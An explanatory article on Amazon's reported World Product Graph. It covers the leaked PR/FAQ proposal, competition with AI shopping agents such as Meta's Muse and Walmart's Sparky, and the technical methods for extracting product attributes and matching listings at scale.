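# Amazon's World Product Graph: the reported plan to catalogue every product sold and hold off AI shopping agents

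## What is the World Product Graph, and how firm is the report of it?

The World Product Graph is a database that Amazon, the American online retailer, reportedly plans to build. It would hold information on virtually every product sold in the world, whether or not Amazon sells it. The news agency Reuters disclosed the plan on November 13, 2026, after seeing an internal Amazon document and talking to people familiar with the matter. The Jerusalem Post's *Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents* ran the same day. The stated aim is to let shoppers research any purchase without leaving Amazon. Reuters also connects the plan with the spread of AI software that shops on people's behalf. Amazon described the document as an outdated brainstorming draft but did not disown it.

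### Listings, graphs, feeds and crawlers

A household needs a new water filter for its coffee machine. Three sellers offer the filter on Amazon, a hardware chain sells it on its own site, and the machine's maker sells it under a part number. Each offer is a listing, meaning one seller's or site's page or record for a product. The five listings have different titles, photographs and prices, but all describe the same filter. Engineers use the term "product matching" for deciding whether two listings describe the same product.

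A product graph stores that filter once. Its entry holds attributes, such as the filter's size and how much water it can treat, and links to the entries of other products. For example, the filter might be linked to four models of coffee machine that it "fits" and to an older, discontinued filter that it "replaces". "Graph" is used in the mathematical sense of points joined by lines, where the points are products and the lines are relations such as "fits". A shopper who knows which coffee machine they own but not the filter's part number needs these links, because a plain price list doesn't show which filter fits.

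The facts in such an entry might come from the machine's maker in a product feed, a structured file or data stream that the maker sends to the shop and keeps up to date. Or the shop might run a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies information from them. The data in a feed is already organized, but only some companies agree to send one. A crawler can reach any page its operator can load, but the operator then has to work out which words on the page are the part number and which are advertising.

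A shopping agent is AI software that searches for, compares or buys products for a user. The owner of the coffee machine could ask an agent to order the right filter without looking at a listing. Some agents belong to shops, such as Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which was called Rufus until Amazon merged it with Alexa in May 2026. Others belong to companies with no shop of their own, and may send the order wherever they find the best match.

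### What the document contains

Amazon's staff begin their case with a shortcoming of Amazon's own site. "Amazon cannot be the go-destination for every shopping mission if customers must leave," they write, in a passage that Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post. They say customers leave to research "product relationships" on Google, brands' websites and review sites. They accept that the answers already exist, but complain that finding them takes laborious searching away from Amazon. The coffee filter is an example of this problem, since the shopper's difficulty is with how two products relate rather than the price of either.

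Some brands and retailers would continuously send product data to the database, and Amazon would also crawl other retailers' websites on its own initiative. According to the document, the project "depends on discovering how brands organize their products on their own websites." Brands' sites are useful for a graph because they can show how products relate to each other. A manufacturer often groups its filters under the machines they fit, while a general retailer may list all filters together. Among the companies Amazon has approached for data, the document lists Coca-Cola and Bayer as contributors and Procter & Gamble as the partner in a trial.

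The project belongs to Amazon's Selection & Catalog Systems unit, under Robert Tekiela, a vice president who did not answer Reuters's request for comment. Judging by its name, the unit manages the range of goods on the site and the records describing them. If so, its staff probably think of the new database more as an extension of the shop's catalog than as a feature of the AI assistant.

The document carries a release date of October 1, 2027.

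### A press release written before the product

That date is easy to misread because Amazon's staff put dates on things that do not yet exist. They propose a new product by writing a PR/FAQ ("press release/frequently asked questions"). The press release announces the product as though it had just gone on sale, and the questions and answers make the business case. In *An insider look at Amazon's culture and processes*, former Amazon executives Bryar and Carr credit this method with most of the company's major products since 2004. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, described it in All Things Distributed's *Working Backwards* (2006). A team first writes the press release, then the questions, then a precise account of what the customer will experience, then the user manual, working step by step toward the technology.

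At AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, a team writes the press release before it requests a budget, assembles staff or writes any code. Bryar and Carr limit the press release to less than one page and the questions to five pages, which is consistent with the six-page memo that Reuters describes. Colin Bryar's guide to the format, Intent HQ's *Working Backwards*, divides the questions into external ones, which customers or reporters might ask at the launch, and internal ones, which are longer and harder. The internal questions cover the risks and costs that Amazon's managers will want to know about, such as whether the product can make money or would reduce sales of another.

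*Amazon's Working Backwards method in action* (2026), a set of teaching slides that AWS staff prepared for a design workshop in February, shows how far the pretense goes. The sample press release is for Circulert, an app that alerts shoppers when something they want comes on sale or drops in price. It has a dateline, "SEATTLE – January 1, 2021," and reports that the company "today launched" the app. It then quotes a nurse in Seattle who used to check her favorite websites every few days and no longer misses a deal. The slides define such a testimonial as "a fictitious quote from a future customer," which participants are supposed to make specific and believable.

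The launch date comes from the same method. In Bryar's template, Intent HQ's *1. Write press release*, the writer begins the summary paragraph with a city, a media outlet and "your proposed launch date." October 1, 2027 is most likely the date somebody at Amazon proposed there, and Reuters accordingly calls it aspirational. A launch on that date would not mean the database was finished. AWS says it releases products in limited early versions and adds to them later, as it did with EC2, its service for renting computing power. A World Product Graph that opened in October 2027 with little besides kitchen appliances would fit that practice.

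Bryar and Carr recall that only a small percentage of the hundreds of PR/FAQs competing for money and engineers each year were approved. Those that managers took seriously could go through ten or more drafts and five or more meetings with senior leaders, and editing continued after approval. The people who spoke to Reuters said Amazon could still change or abandon this project, for financial or other reasons.

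Staff write a PR/FAQ to argue for a product, so it is no evidence that the product exists. In a leaked copy, it can also be hard to tell what time a sentence refers to. A statement that a brand has joined might come from the mock press release and describe an imagined October 2027, or it might come from the internal questions and describe how things stood when the staff wrote it. The mention of a "CEO-level P&G/Amazon summit" sounds like the internal part, since hardly any company would put that phrase in a press release. The claim about Coca-Cola and Bayer is harder to place. Reuters reports it as something that has already happened, and none of the three companies responded to its questions.

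### Who stands behind each claim

Other outlets retold the story within a day, but none of them independently confirmed it. *Amazon's Plan to Index the World's Online Shopping Data* (2026), on the technology site Slashdot, says cautiously that Amazon "is considering" the database. *Секретный план* (2026), from the Russian state-owned business agency ПРАЙМ (Prime), goes further and says Amazon expects to launch on October 1, 2027. InternetUA's *Таємний план Amazon* (2026), which took the news from another Ukrainian outlet that had it from Reuters, attributes the report of staff moves to "sources," although only one person told Reuters about them.

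ПРАЙМ's retelling attributes the aim of countering rival shopping agents to the people who spoke to Reuters. Both ПРАЙМ and InternetUA report that Amazon answered the document's criticism of its assistant by citing an accuracy figure of about 97%.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Amazon has a proposal for a database of virtually every product, including goods it does not sell | The document and unnamed people; Amazon's statement treats the document as real |
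| Shoppers should not need to leave Amazon to research a purchase | The document, in words that Reuters quotes |
| Amazon would crawl other retailers' websites | The document, in Reuters's paraphrase |
| Coca-Cola and Bayer have agreed to contribute data | The document alone |
| Selection & Catalog Systems has charge of the project | The document |
| The release date is October 1, 2027 | The document, as the date on a mock press release |
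| Amazon is moving staff to the project | One unnamed person |
| Amazon might change or drop the project | Unnamed people; Amazon's statement is compatible with this |
| The database would help against other companies' shopping agents | Reuters in its own voice; unnamed people, according to ПРАЙМ |
| Amazon's assistant often gives inaccurate information | The document; Amazon disputes it, according to ПРАЙМ and InternetUA |
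| The database could cut into Google's lead in search, hold off Walmart and draw shoppers from smaller sites | Reuters's inference |

The best-supported claim is that the proposal exists. Reuters read the document, and Amazon's statement refers to "a brainstorming document such as this one," which implies that it is real. The claims about Google and Walmart are less certain. They are a reporter's judgment of what a complete database could do for Amazon, and they may well be right, but they depend on Amazon building the database and on shoppers caring about it.

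Amazon told Reuters that drafts and outdated documents "often paint an incomplete picture" and that the existence of this one "doesn't necessarily reflect our current plans." The word "necessarily" leaves open the possibility that the plan is current. Amazon did not name any part of the proposal that it had rejected, and it added that it is always working on ideas to make its catalog "comprehensive, accurate, and helpful for customers." The statement could be a polite way of saying that the idea is dead, or a way to avoid discussing a live project. A serious PR/FAQ goes through many drafts, so the document could be out of date simply because a newer version has replaced it.

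According to The Jerusalem Post, one of the people familiar with the plan told Reuters that Amazon is moving employees internally to start the project. Bryar and Carr recall that few proposals win approval, so if the draft were the only evidence, there would be good reason to expect nothing to come of it. But AWS writes the press release before assigning a team and a budget, so a project that is already taking on people has probably passed the stage at which most proposals fail. That would make its chances a good deal better than those of an average PR/FAQ, though nobody has published figures that show how much better. This inference rests on one person, whose position at Amazon and view of the project readers cannot judge. A second source for the staff moves, or a run of job advertisements for the project, would strengthen the report more than another look at the draft.

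Reuters could not determine whether or when Amazon will carry out the plan, or whether October 1, 2027 is a realistic deadline for making it public. It also could not establish how Amazon means to crawl retailers' pages or whether Amazon would need permission in every case. The quoted parts of the document do not show how much of the database would come from feeds, which brands agree to send, and how much from crawling, which retailers may not have agreed to.

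## Why would Amazon want data on products it does not sell?

The household with the coffee machine may own a model that Amazon has never stocked. Amazon sells the filter, but without a record of the machine it cannot tell the owner that the filter fits. The owner checks on Google or the maker's website, and may well buy the filter there. If so, Amazon loses the sale because it lacks data on a machine it doesn't sell. That is the simplest reason for wanting the World Product Graph. The other reasons concern advertising and who will be doing the shopping in a few years.

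### Where a shopper starts

A shopper who starts on Google sees Google's ads first. Google also decides which shops and reviews to list, and in what order. If the shopper follows a link to a hardware chain and buys there, the chain makes the sale and Amazon never learns that anyone was looking. If the shopper buys from Amazon instead, Amazon may have paid Google for the ad that brought them there. A shopper who starts on Amazon sees ads that sellers have paid Amazon to show, then Amazon's recommendations, then Amazon's order button.

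Online shops depend heavily on shoppers who start on other sites. The software company Adobe tracks visits to American retail sites. Its *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) attributes 31.5% of revenue on Cyber Monday, the Monday after Thanksgiving, to paid search, meaning ads that shops buy on search engines. Another 25.1% came through "affiliates and partners," a category that includes social media influencers.

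In 2025 the investment bank Morgan Stanley reported that 57% of online shoppers begin their research on Google and 16% on Amazon. But when shoppers know exactly which product they want, 41% of searches start on Amazon, 23% on Google and 18% at Walmart. A Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post cites these figures as background to the plan.

The contrast suggests that Amazon is strong when shoppers are ready to buy and weak when they are starting to look. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October 2025 that few experiences beat Amazon for people who know what they want, while those who are unsure often want to ask questions and narrow the choice. A database of how products relate is aimed at these unsure shoppers.

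The figures do not show how many sales Amazon loses. Somebody who researches filters on Google may still order one from Amazon, and the 57% includes everyone who does this. One set of figures cannot be subtracted from the other, because the first counts shoppers and the second counts searches. The figures also do not show why people prefer Google for research. Amazon's staff blame missing information, which more data could fix. But some shoppers may go to Google because they want advice from someone other than the retailer, and a bigger database at Amazon would do little to bring them back.

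### What a shopping agent would leave to Amazon

Now suppose the owner of the coffee machine leaves the purchase to an agent that can order from several shops. If the agent picks Amazon, Amazon still takes the payment, packs and delivers the filter, and earns its margin or its fee from the seller. But the owner hasn't looked at an Amazon page, and so has seen no ads and no suggestion to add descaling tablets. Next month the agent may choose Walmart because its filter is fifty cents cheaper.

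Muse, an AI assistant that Meta released in September 2026, already shops roughly this way. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*, calls it a threat to Amazon because it bypasses the ads people see when they visit the site themselves.

Amazon has a lot of advertising revenue to lose. *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon earned $19.64 billion from advertising in July to September 2026 and $78.0 billion over twelve months. The quarterly figure was 9.7% of net sales, which makes advertising look like a sideline.

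Advertising revenue looks much larger when compared with profit. Amazon (2026) reports operating income of $8.7 billion for its North American segment and $1.6 billion for its international one. These segments cover everything except the cloud business, including both the shops and the ads. Together they earned $10.3 billion, little more than half of what advertisers paid. Amazon does not publish its profit on ads, but showing an ad costs far less than shipping a box. If Amazon keeps about 52 cents of each advertising dollar as profit, ads account for all of the two segments' operating income, and the rest of their business breaks even.

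Agents threaten only part of that money. The total includes ads on Amazon's Prime Video streaming service and on other companies' sites, and Amazon does not say how much comes from its own store. If agents did a tenth of the shopping and ad revenue fell in proportion, Amazon would lose at most $7.8 billion a year.

Some of the advertising might also change form rather than disappear. Describing its strategy, Walmart (2025) wrote that images designed to stir emotion may influence agents less than people. It expected to need advertising strategies tailored to agents, and a version of search engine optimization (arranging pages so that search engines rank them highly) made for them. But if shops start paying to advertise to agents, they will presumably pay the company that runs the agent. For Muse that is Meta, which already earns most of its revenue from advertising.

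The World Product Graph could give shoppers less reason to use another company's agent by letting Alexa for Shopping answer questions about any product. That may not be enough for people who want an agent to find the best price. In a YouGov poll cited by EMARKETER, a market research firm, 42% of American adults were somewhat or very likely to let an agent buy for them if it could guarantee the best possible price. To satisfy those people, Amazon would have to record other shops' prices as well as product facts, and tell customers when another shop is cheaper.

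### Walmart inside ChatGPT and Gemini

Walmart has tried to reach shoppers where they start shopping. In October 2025, it announced that customers would soon be able to buy its goods inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, using a feature called Instant Checkout (Walmart, 2025). GeekWire reports that Instant Checkout "fell flat" and that OpenAI has since worked with Walmart and the e-commerce company Shopify on showing products in ChatGPT instead.

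The next arrangement let Walmart keep more control over the shopping. In January 2026, Walmart (2026) described how its goods would appear in Gemini, Google's chatbot. Customers who link their Walmart account get suggestions based on what they have bought before, online and in stores. Walmart also adds the new order to what is already in their cart. It has since put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

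Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, explained the reasoning in Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*. Walmart's agent, Sparky, works with the chatbot's agent so that Walmart can run the shopping experience within the chat "rather than being invisible on the customer's journey." In the coffee filter example, the search would start with Google or OpenAI, but Walmart would still make the recommendation and the sale. This avoids the worst of the warehouse problem as long as the AI companies continue to allow Sparky in their chatbots.

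Walmart is also accommodating AI agents that visit its own site. In October 2026 it introduced Agent Profiles, an Agent Gateway and a set of terms for agents (Walmart, *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026). It is one of Muse's partners, along with Shopify and the electronics chain Best Buy. Amazon is not a partner, and it blocked Muse in September.

Only 18% of searches for a known product begin at Walmart, compared with 41% at Amazon, so a chatbot is more likely to bring Walmart shoppers it would not otherwise have had. The same chatbot might divert shoppers who would have gone to Amazon anyway. EMARKETER expects early movers such as Walmart to gain an outsize advantage, and describes Amazon as understandably reluctant to hurt its advertising business.

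Nobody outside Walmart can yet tell how well its approach is working. Best (2026), in *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals*, reports that the company credits Sparky with a 40% increase in basket size. Some of the difference may come from who uses Sparky, since people with long shopping lists have more reason to ask for help. The figure also doesn't show how many of those baskets began in ChatGPT or Gemini.

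### How much do agents sell?

To show the stakes, GeekWire cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that more than 30% of online commerce, or about $3.1 trillion in transactions, could run through AI agents by 2030. Accenture earns fees by helping companies adopt AI, so it benefits when retailers believe that agents are coming soon. The estimate is also vague, because "run through" could cover anything from an agent that places an order to a chatbot that suggests a brand, and the two would affect Amazon's advertising very differently.

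Adobe has an interest too, since it sells software for reaching both human customers and AI agents. But it publishes measurements along with its forecasts, so readers can check the forecasts. In September 2026 it predicted that visits to American retailers from AI services would rise 130% over the holiday season (Rijo, 2026, *Adobe puts US online holiday spend at $275.1 billion, up 6.7%*). On Cyber Monday the measured rise was 91%. One day is not enough to judge a forecast for a whole season, and visits earlier in November had more than doubled. Still, growth is slowing as the number of visits grows. Adobe puts the increase over two years at 1,373%, which implies that visits rose about 670% in the first year.

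Visitors from AI services are increasingly likely to buy. On Cyber Monday 2026, their visits were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than visits from other sources, up from 17% a year earlier. They also brought in 103% more revenue per visit, up from 35%.

None of this gives the share of sales that AI brings in. GeekRadar's *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (2026) points out that doubling a small channel and doubling a large one produce the same headline. Adobe's method also counts a shopper who clicks the link in a chatbot's answer but misses one who reads the same answer and types the model number into the shop's app. It can also credit the chatbot with a shopper who had already decided and only wanted the link to the store.

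More importantly for Amazon, Adobe is counting people who click a link and then browse a shop's site, where they can still see ads. It is not counting agents that complete orders by themselves, and no published figure shows what share of online sales those agents make.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse in its first weeks. More than a quarter of users shopped with it, and the average purchase topped $200. If 2.5 million people each made one purchase, Muse's sales would be about $500 million over roughly six weeks. Amazon's North American segment took in $112.9 billion in the third quarter, or more than $50 billion in a typical six weeks, so Muse's sales would be around 1% of Amazon's. This rough estimate could be several times too low if people bought repeatedly, or too high if some of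 the "shopping" was only browsing.

Amazon's own assistant appears to sell far more. Amazon estimates that in 2025 the assistant, then called Rufus, drove nearly $12 billion in sales that would not otherwise have happened. Amazon's cloud business now sells the same technology to other retailers, so the company has a reason to advertise a large number.

### Jassy's view that outside agents are "not great"

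Jassy plays down the immediate threat from outside agents. On October 29, 2026, he told analysts that few customers do much shopping through them and that the experience is "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer ..." *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes his prediction that Alexa for Shopping will be the "primary" agent people use to shop at Amazon, although he expects Amazon to work with outside agents too.

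He had been more specific a year earlier, when he complained that outside agents had no personalization or shopping history and often got prices and delivery estimates wrong (CX Dive, 2025). He also expected Amazon to find ways to partner with them, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon CEO expects to 'find ways' to partner* (2025). CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reports that he made this conditional on the "right exchange of value." A year later, Amazon had still not become a Muse partner.

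Fair evidence suggests he is right about the present. Instant Checkout failed to catch on, and the estimate for Muse is small next to Amazon's sales. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 69% of American consumers planned to use AI in their holiday shopping, but the most popular uses were finding deals, comparing prices and summarizing promotions, none of which requires AI to place the order.

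Amazon's advertising figures are also consistent with his view. Growth fell from 26% in the second quarter to 11% in the third, but Prime Day, Amazon's big annual sale, had moved from July to June in most large countries, which took a burst of advertising out of the third quarter. Jassy said outside agents did not cause the drop, and Amazon expects growth in the high teens in the fourth quarter. Weak growth that quarter would be stronger evidence that agents are hurting advertising, because the Prime Day move could not explain it.

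Most of the evidence against him concerns where AI shopping is heading. Muse overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's App Store, and Zuckerberg says shopping is its most common use. People spend $200 at a time through it, which suggests they find it at least somewhat useful. Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, is among those who see Muse as a test for Amazon.

Jassy also has an interest in the answer, and Amazon partly controls it. An agent that cannot enter the Amazon store will be less convenient for people who shop there. He argues that Alexa for Shopping is better because it already knows a customer's past purchases, address and payment details, but outside agents lack the purchase history largely because Amazon does not share it. He reports that more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in a year and that American users spend 50% more per order than non-users.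 As with Sparky, though, people making bigger purchases may be more likely to ask for help.

Even if Jassy is right, Amazon still has a reason to build the database, mainly because shoppers leave its site to research products, as they did on Google long before Muse existed. The rise in visits from chatbots suggests that some of this research is now moving to AI services, while people still buy from shops. Amazon could keep taking orders for years while other companies decide which products people come to it for.

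## How is a database of every product built?

Amazon has not published a design for the World Product Graph. Engineers at Amazon and other companies have described methods for building such a database in papers, but Amazon may or may not use them for this project. Engineers usually start by collecting pages and feeds, then sort the products by type, extract facts about them, and work out which listings describe the same product. Then they settle disagreements between sources, record how products relate to each other, and keep prices up to date.

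An invented printer cartridge illustrates these steps. Its maker, Halden, calls it the "47XL High Yield Black Ink Cartridge" and says it fits the P610, P620 and P650 printers. An office supplies chain sells the same cartridge as "HLDN 47 XL blk ink 1pk" and doesn't mention printers. A marketplace seller offers "genuine black ink for all Halden P600 series, FAST SHIPPING," and shows the number 47XL only in a photograph of the box. A shopper who owns a Halden P640 asks whether the cartridge fits.

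It does not. The P640 takes a different cartridge, the 52XL, but Halden gives this information only on its page for the printer.

### From pages to facts

Halden might send Amazon a feed. The office chain competes with Amazon and probably would not, so Amazon would have to crawl its site, assuming the law allows it. Software then has to find the facts on each crawled page.

Xin Luna Dong, who led Amazon's early research on product graphs, used film websites to explain one solution in *Challenges and Innovations in Building a Product Knowledge Graph* (2017). The software starts with a film whose director is already in the database, finds that name on the film's page, and learns where the site puts directors' names. It can then pick out the director of every other film on the site. Dong's team collected 1.25 million facts from 33 small film sites this way, and about 90% of them were correct.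 Shops also build their pages from templates, so if the software finds one cartridge's known page yield in the third row of a table, the yields of the other cartridges are probably in that row too.

Next, each listing needs a type, such as "ink cartridge." The type determines which attributes to look for, since a cartridge has a color and a page yield but no screen size. Shops usually arrange types in a tree, with each type under a single parent. Dong, He and colleagues (2020) found in *AutoKnow* that this arrangement suits products badly. A hunting knife, for example, belongs under both knives and hunting gear.

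Software then fills in the attributes, a step called extraction. For the office chain's listing, it has to turn "blk" into "black" and recognize "HLDN" as Halden. For the marketplace seller's listing, it has to identify the cartridge as a 47XL from the photograph. If this works, all three listings end up with the same brand, model and color, which makes it much easier to tell that they describe one product.

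### Comparing a billion listings

Small differences matter more in product matching than in most other kinds of record matching. "Jon" and "John" may well be the same person. But Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis point out in *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (2026) that a 128GB device and a 256GB one are different products, even if their descriptions are otherwise identical. Halden's 47XL is likewise a different product from its standard 47, which holds less ink.

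Comparing every listing with every other would also take too long. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n listings, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion listings, and a system that checked a million pairs a second would need almost 16,000 years. Suppose the software first sorts the listings into ten million groups of 100, with black Halden cartridges together in one group, and compares listings only within a group. Each group has 4,950 pairs, for a total of about 5 × 10¹⁰, which the same system could check in about 14 hours.

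Engineers call this first sorting "blocking," and later steps cannot correct its mistakes. If the office chain's listing lands in the wrong group, the software will never compare it with Halden's. This could easily happen if the software groups listings by shared words, because "HLDN 47 XL blk ink" and "47XL High Yield Black Ink Cartridge" share only the word "ink."

The alternative is to have a language model convert each listing into a long series of numbers, so that listings with similar meanings get similar numbers. Karapiperis and colleagues found that this handles abbreviations better but is worse at distinguishing details such as version numbers. It correctly places "PS5" close to "PlayStation 5," but also places "PlayStation 4" close to it. Using both methods together found the most true matches, or nearly the most, in each of their tests.

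Engineers also have to decide how much two products may differ before they get separate entries. *PURE* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test developed at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, uses two levels. Listings match at the "base level" if they share an underlying design, and at the "variant level" only if they also have the same attributes, such as color and size. A black 47XL and a blue one would match only at the base level, so a product graph would store them as two entries joined by a "variant of" link.

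At this scale, even a tiny error rate produces a lot of errors. If a billion listings have ten attributes each, the database holds ten billion values, and an error rate of 0.1% leaves ten million of them wrong.

### When the listings disagree

Halden lists three printers for the 47XL, while the marketplace seller says it fits the whole P600 series. One way to settle this is to rank the sources. In an article about its product graph from around 2018, Amazon gives the example of a blog that dates *Forrest Gump* to 1993 and the film database IMDb, which dates it to 1994. The software uses IMDb's date because IMDb is the more trusted source. For cartridges, it would presumably use the manufacturer's list. Choosing the most common answer would be riskier, because sellers copy each other's descriptions and one seller's mistake can end up on fifty sites.

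Trusting Halden still doesn't quite answer the shopper's question. The P640 is missing from the cartridge's list, but the printer may be newer than the page. A missing "fits" link can mean two products don't fit, or just that nobody has recorded whether they do. Software can safely treat the products as incompatible only if there is reason to think the list is complete. The best evidence here is Halden's page for the P640, which lists the 52XL. With that link in the database, an assistant could tell the shopper which cartridge to buy instead.

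"Replaces" links are similarly difficult to identify. If Halden drops the 47XL and brings out a 48XL for the same printers, software might guess the link from the two identical lists of printers. But the 47 and 47XL also fit the same printers, and neither replaces the other, so the software needs more evidence, such as a notice on Halden's site that the older cartridge is discontinued.

Prices and stock levels go out of date fastest. To check a billion listings once a day, a crawler would have to load about 11,600 pages every second. A feed is more efficient because the shop can send only what has changed. For a fair comparison, Amazon would most need prices from its rivals, but they have the least reason to send them.

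### Amazon's product graph, 2017 to 2021

Amazon's researchers had much the same ambition nine years before the leak. In her 2017 slides, Dong describes the aim as "an authoritative knowledge graph for all products in the world." A knowledge graph is a database of things and the relations between them. The abstract of a talk with the same title at NIPS, a machine learning conference, lists "harvesting product knowledge from the web" first among four lines of research.

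Much of the early work was on films, for which good databases already existed. Dong's team matched film records in IMDb with those in Freebase, a general database, at about 99% precision and 99% recall. Precision is the share of claimed matches that are right, and recall is the share of true matches that the software finds. This took 1.5 million hand-labeled examples. The team then had the software select the most useful examples to label. With 15,000 labels, which 30 people could produce in a week, precision stayed at 99% and recall fell to about 95%.

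Ordinary products were harder. According to Dong's slides, Wikipedia is little help with them, many new ones appear every day, and retailers make the data unreliable by gaming the system.

AutoKnow, the system that Dong and colleagues described in 2020, was an attempt to handle such products with little human help. It had five components:

- **Types:** finding new product types in titles and customers' searches, and attaching them to the existing tree.
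- **Relevant attributes:** working out which attributes apply to each type and which ones affect what people buy, partly from how often reviews and searches mention them.
- **Missing values:** extracting values from product titles and descriptions.
- **Cleaning:** spotting values that clash with the rest of the description, such as the flavor "Pink" on a bag of mint chocolates.
- **Synonyms:** recognizing that "choc." and "chocolate" mean the same thing.

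Most of the training examples came from the catalog. If a seller entered "cherry" as the flavor and the word also appeared in the title, the software could use that title to learn how sellers mention flavors.

AutoKnow collected over a billion facts about more than 30 million products, covering about 11,000 types of grocery, health, beauty and baby goods. Compared with Amazon's existing catalog, precision rose by an average of 7.6 percentage points and recall by 16.4. The results varied widely between attributes. For one grocery attribute, the share of missing or wrong values fell from 99% to 31%. For one attribute of baby products, it went from 99% to almost 100%, because the original data was too poor for the software to learn much from it. Even the best result left 21% of values missing or wrong.

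The cleaning component removed 1.77 million values for two attributes. About nine in ten were wrong, so it also deleted roughly 177,000 correct ones.

AutoKnow used only Amazon's catalog and its records of what customers searched for, bought and wrote. To see what this left out, Dong and colleagues looked for the correct values for 22 combinations of product type and attribute. They found 71% of the values in the text on Amazon's product pages and another 4% in the images. For the remaining 25%, they had to use other sources, such as manufacturers' websites. The sample is small, but it is a strong argument for crawling other sites, because reading Amazon's own pages better would not recover those values.

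By May 2021, Dong was describing the work as "A 100-Year Project" in *Zero to One Billion* (2021). Her slides list matching, extraction and cleaning among the industry's successes. Inferring new facts from old ones is on the "not yet" list because the quality was too low. "Knowledge fusion," which means combining sources that may disagree, is also on that list because it was "not fully needed yet." The World Product Graph would need it, because a database built from feeds and crawled pages could have dozens of sources for the same fact.

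### Cheaper extraction

Language models have since made extraction much cheaper. *Scaling E-Commerce Attribute Extraction with Parallel Decoding* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon has run on hundreds of millions of products. For each product type, a large language model looks at a sample of products and lists up to 20 attributes that matter to buyers. A much smaller model, trained on 100,000 examples that the large model completed, then fills in the values for every product.

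Language models normally write one word after another. The small model can fill in all the blanks at the same time because a blender's wattage, for example, doesn't depend on its color. This makes it about nine times faster. Processing 30 million products took 36 hours and cost about $5,000, compared with $63,000 for the large model. At the small model's price, a billion listings would cost about $167,000. Crawled pages are longer and messier than catalog entries, so the real figure would be higher, but Amazon could easily afford several times as much.

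Accuracy is the bigger problem. About 85% of the small model's answers were right, according to both a language model that checked 20,000 products and people who checked 500. This includes the 33% of cases in which the description gave no value and the model correctly left the field blank. The model gave a plainly wrong value in 1.7% of cases and missed a stated value in 3.5%. Another 4.6% of its answers had no clear basis in the text, although about half were sensible guesses, such as "plastic" for a product described as BPA-free. Counting only the plainly wrong values, ten billion fields would contain 170 million errors.

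The system also works only from text. It would miss the "47XL" in the marketplace seller's photograph.

*Beyond Exact Match* (2026) reports that the scoring method affects extraction results more than the choice of model or the wording of its instructions. Many answer keys count a valid value as wrong because its format or wording differs from the expected one. Strict scoring might reject "blk" for the cartridge's color, while lenient scoring would accept it. An 85% from Amazon and a 75% from another laboratory could therefore describe equally good systems that were scored differently.

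### How well does matching work?

Many studies of matching start from a short list of candidate pairs and skip the blocking step. Karapiperis and colleagues tested the whole process, using models not specially trained for the task. The table shows the best result on each dataset. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score, which is high only if both are high and has a maximum of 1.

| Data | Listings compared | Best F1 |
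|---|---|---|
| Abt-Buy | 1,082 with 1,093 | 0.87 |
| Retailers, cleaned | 1,491 with 1,466 | 0.82 |
| Retailers, noisy | 12,023 with 12,023 | 0.67 |
| Amazon-Google | 1,364 with 3,227 | 0.53 |
| Amazon-Walmart | 2,555 with 22,075 | 0.49 |
| WDC Products | 100,000 with 2 million | 0.19 |

The best systems on the first five sets all used a language model to judge each candidate pair. This would have cost too much for WDC Products, so the researchers used simpler models there. Many products in that set differ only in a version number or capacity, which simpler models have trouble detecting. The software also proposed ten candidates for every product, however few true matches the product had, which lowers precision. The 0.19 score therefore mostly reflects the lack of a language model. The language models tested were GPT-5 and a small open model, so current ones would probably improve the other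 scores.

The delivery company DoorDash has to match billions of merchant records with tens of millions of products, a task comparable in size to the one Amazon would face. It keeps costs down by saving its most capable model for difficult matches. *Retrieve, Match, Escalate* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. For each record, the software finds 20 possible matches by comparing text, images and barcodes. A small model then scores them. The system immediately accepts or rejects the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to an AI agent that can examine the photographs and search the web. Each use of the agent costs about 7,000 times as much as a check by the small model.

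Searching the web can catch mistakes that people miss. A DoorDash operator and an auditor had both matched two listings for a six-quart Dutch oven that looked the same, but the agent looked up the barcode and found that one pot was stainless steel and the other enameled cast iron. On the hardest pairs, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for trained staff. In a sample of about two million records, adding the agent raised the share that DoorDash could link to a product from 68% to 77%, at a target of 98% precision. Some of the remaining records had no corresponding product in the catalog.

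Products with barcodes still need matching, because some of the barcodes in DoorDash's data are corrupted or shared by unrelated products. The small model had learned to rely on barcodes too much. In a test with many such cases, it could find only 20% of the true matches while keeping precision at 98%. Wang and colleagues retrained it with extra examples in which the barcodes agreed but the names did not, and the figure rose to 77%. They have not yet confirmed the improvement on a fresh sample of ordinary products.

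A larger model would not necessarily do better. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 1,215 training runs on nine datasets, varying the model's size, its original training and the way it compares two records. Larger models had no consistent advantage, and when the test data differed from the training data, they could rely more on clues that worked only in the training data. Models that write out their answer in words performed best on unfamiliar data. This matters for Amazon because its training examples would probably come largely from its own catalog, while the crawled listings would come from shops that write their descriptions differently.

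Even strong models struggle to tell product variants apart. You et al. collected pairs of listings that two matching systems had both misjudged and turned them into 1,457 questions. Ten recent models scored between 47.1% and 86.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, perhaps partly because an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions. These scores are lower than DoorDash's 96.7%, but the models could not search the web, and the researchers had deliberately chosen pairs that software gets wrong.

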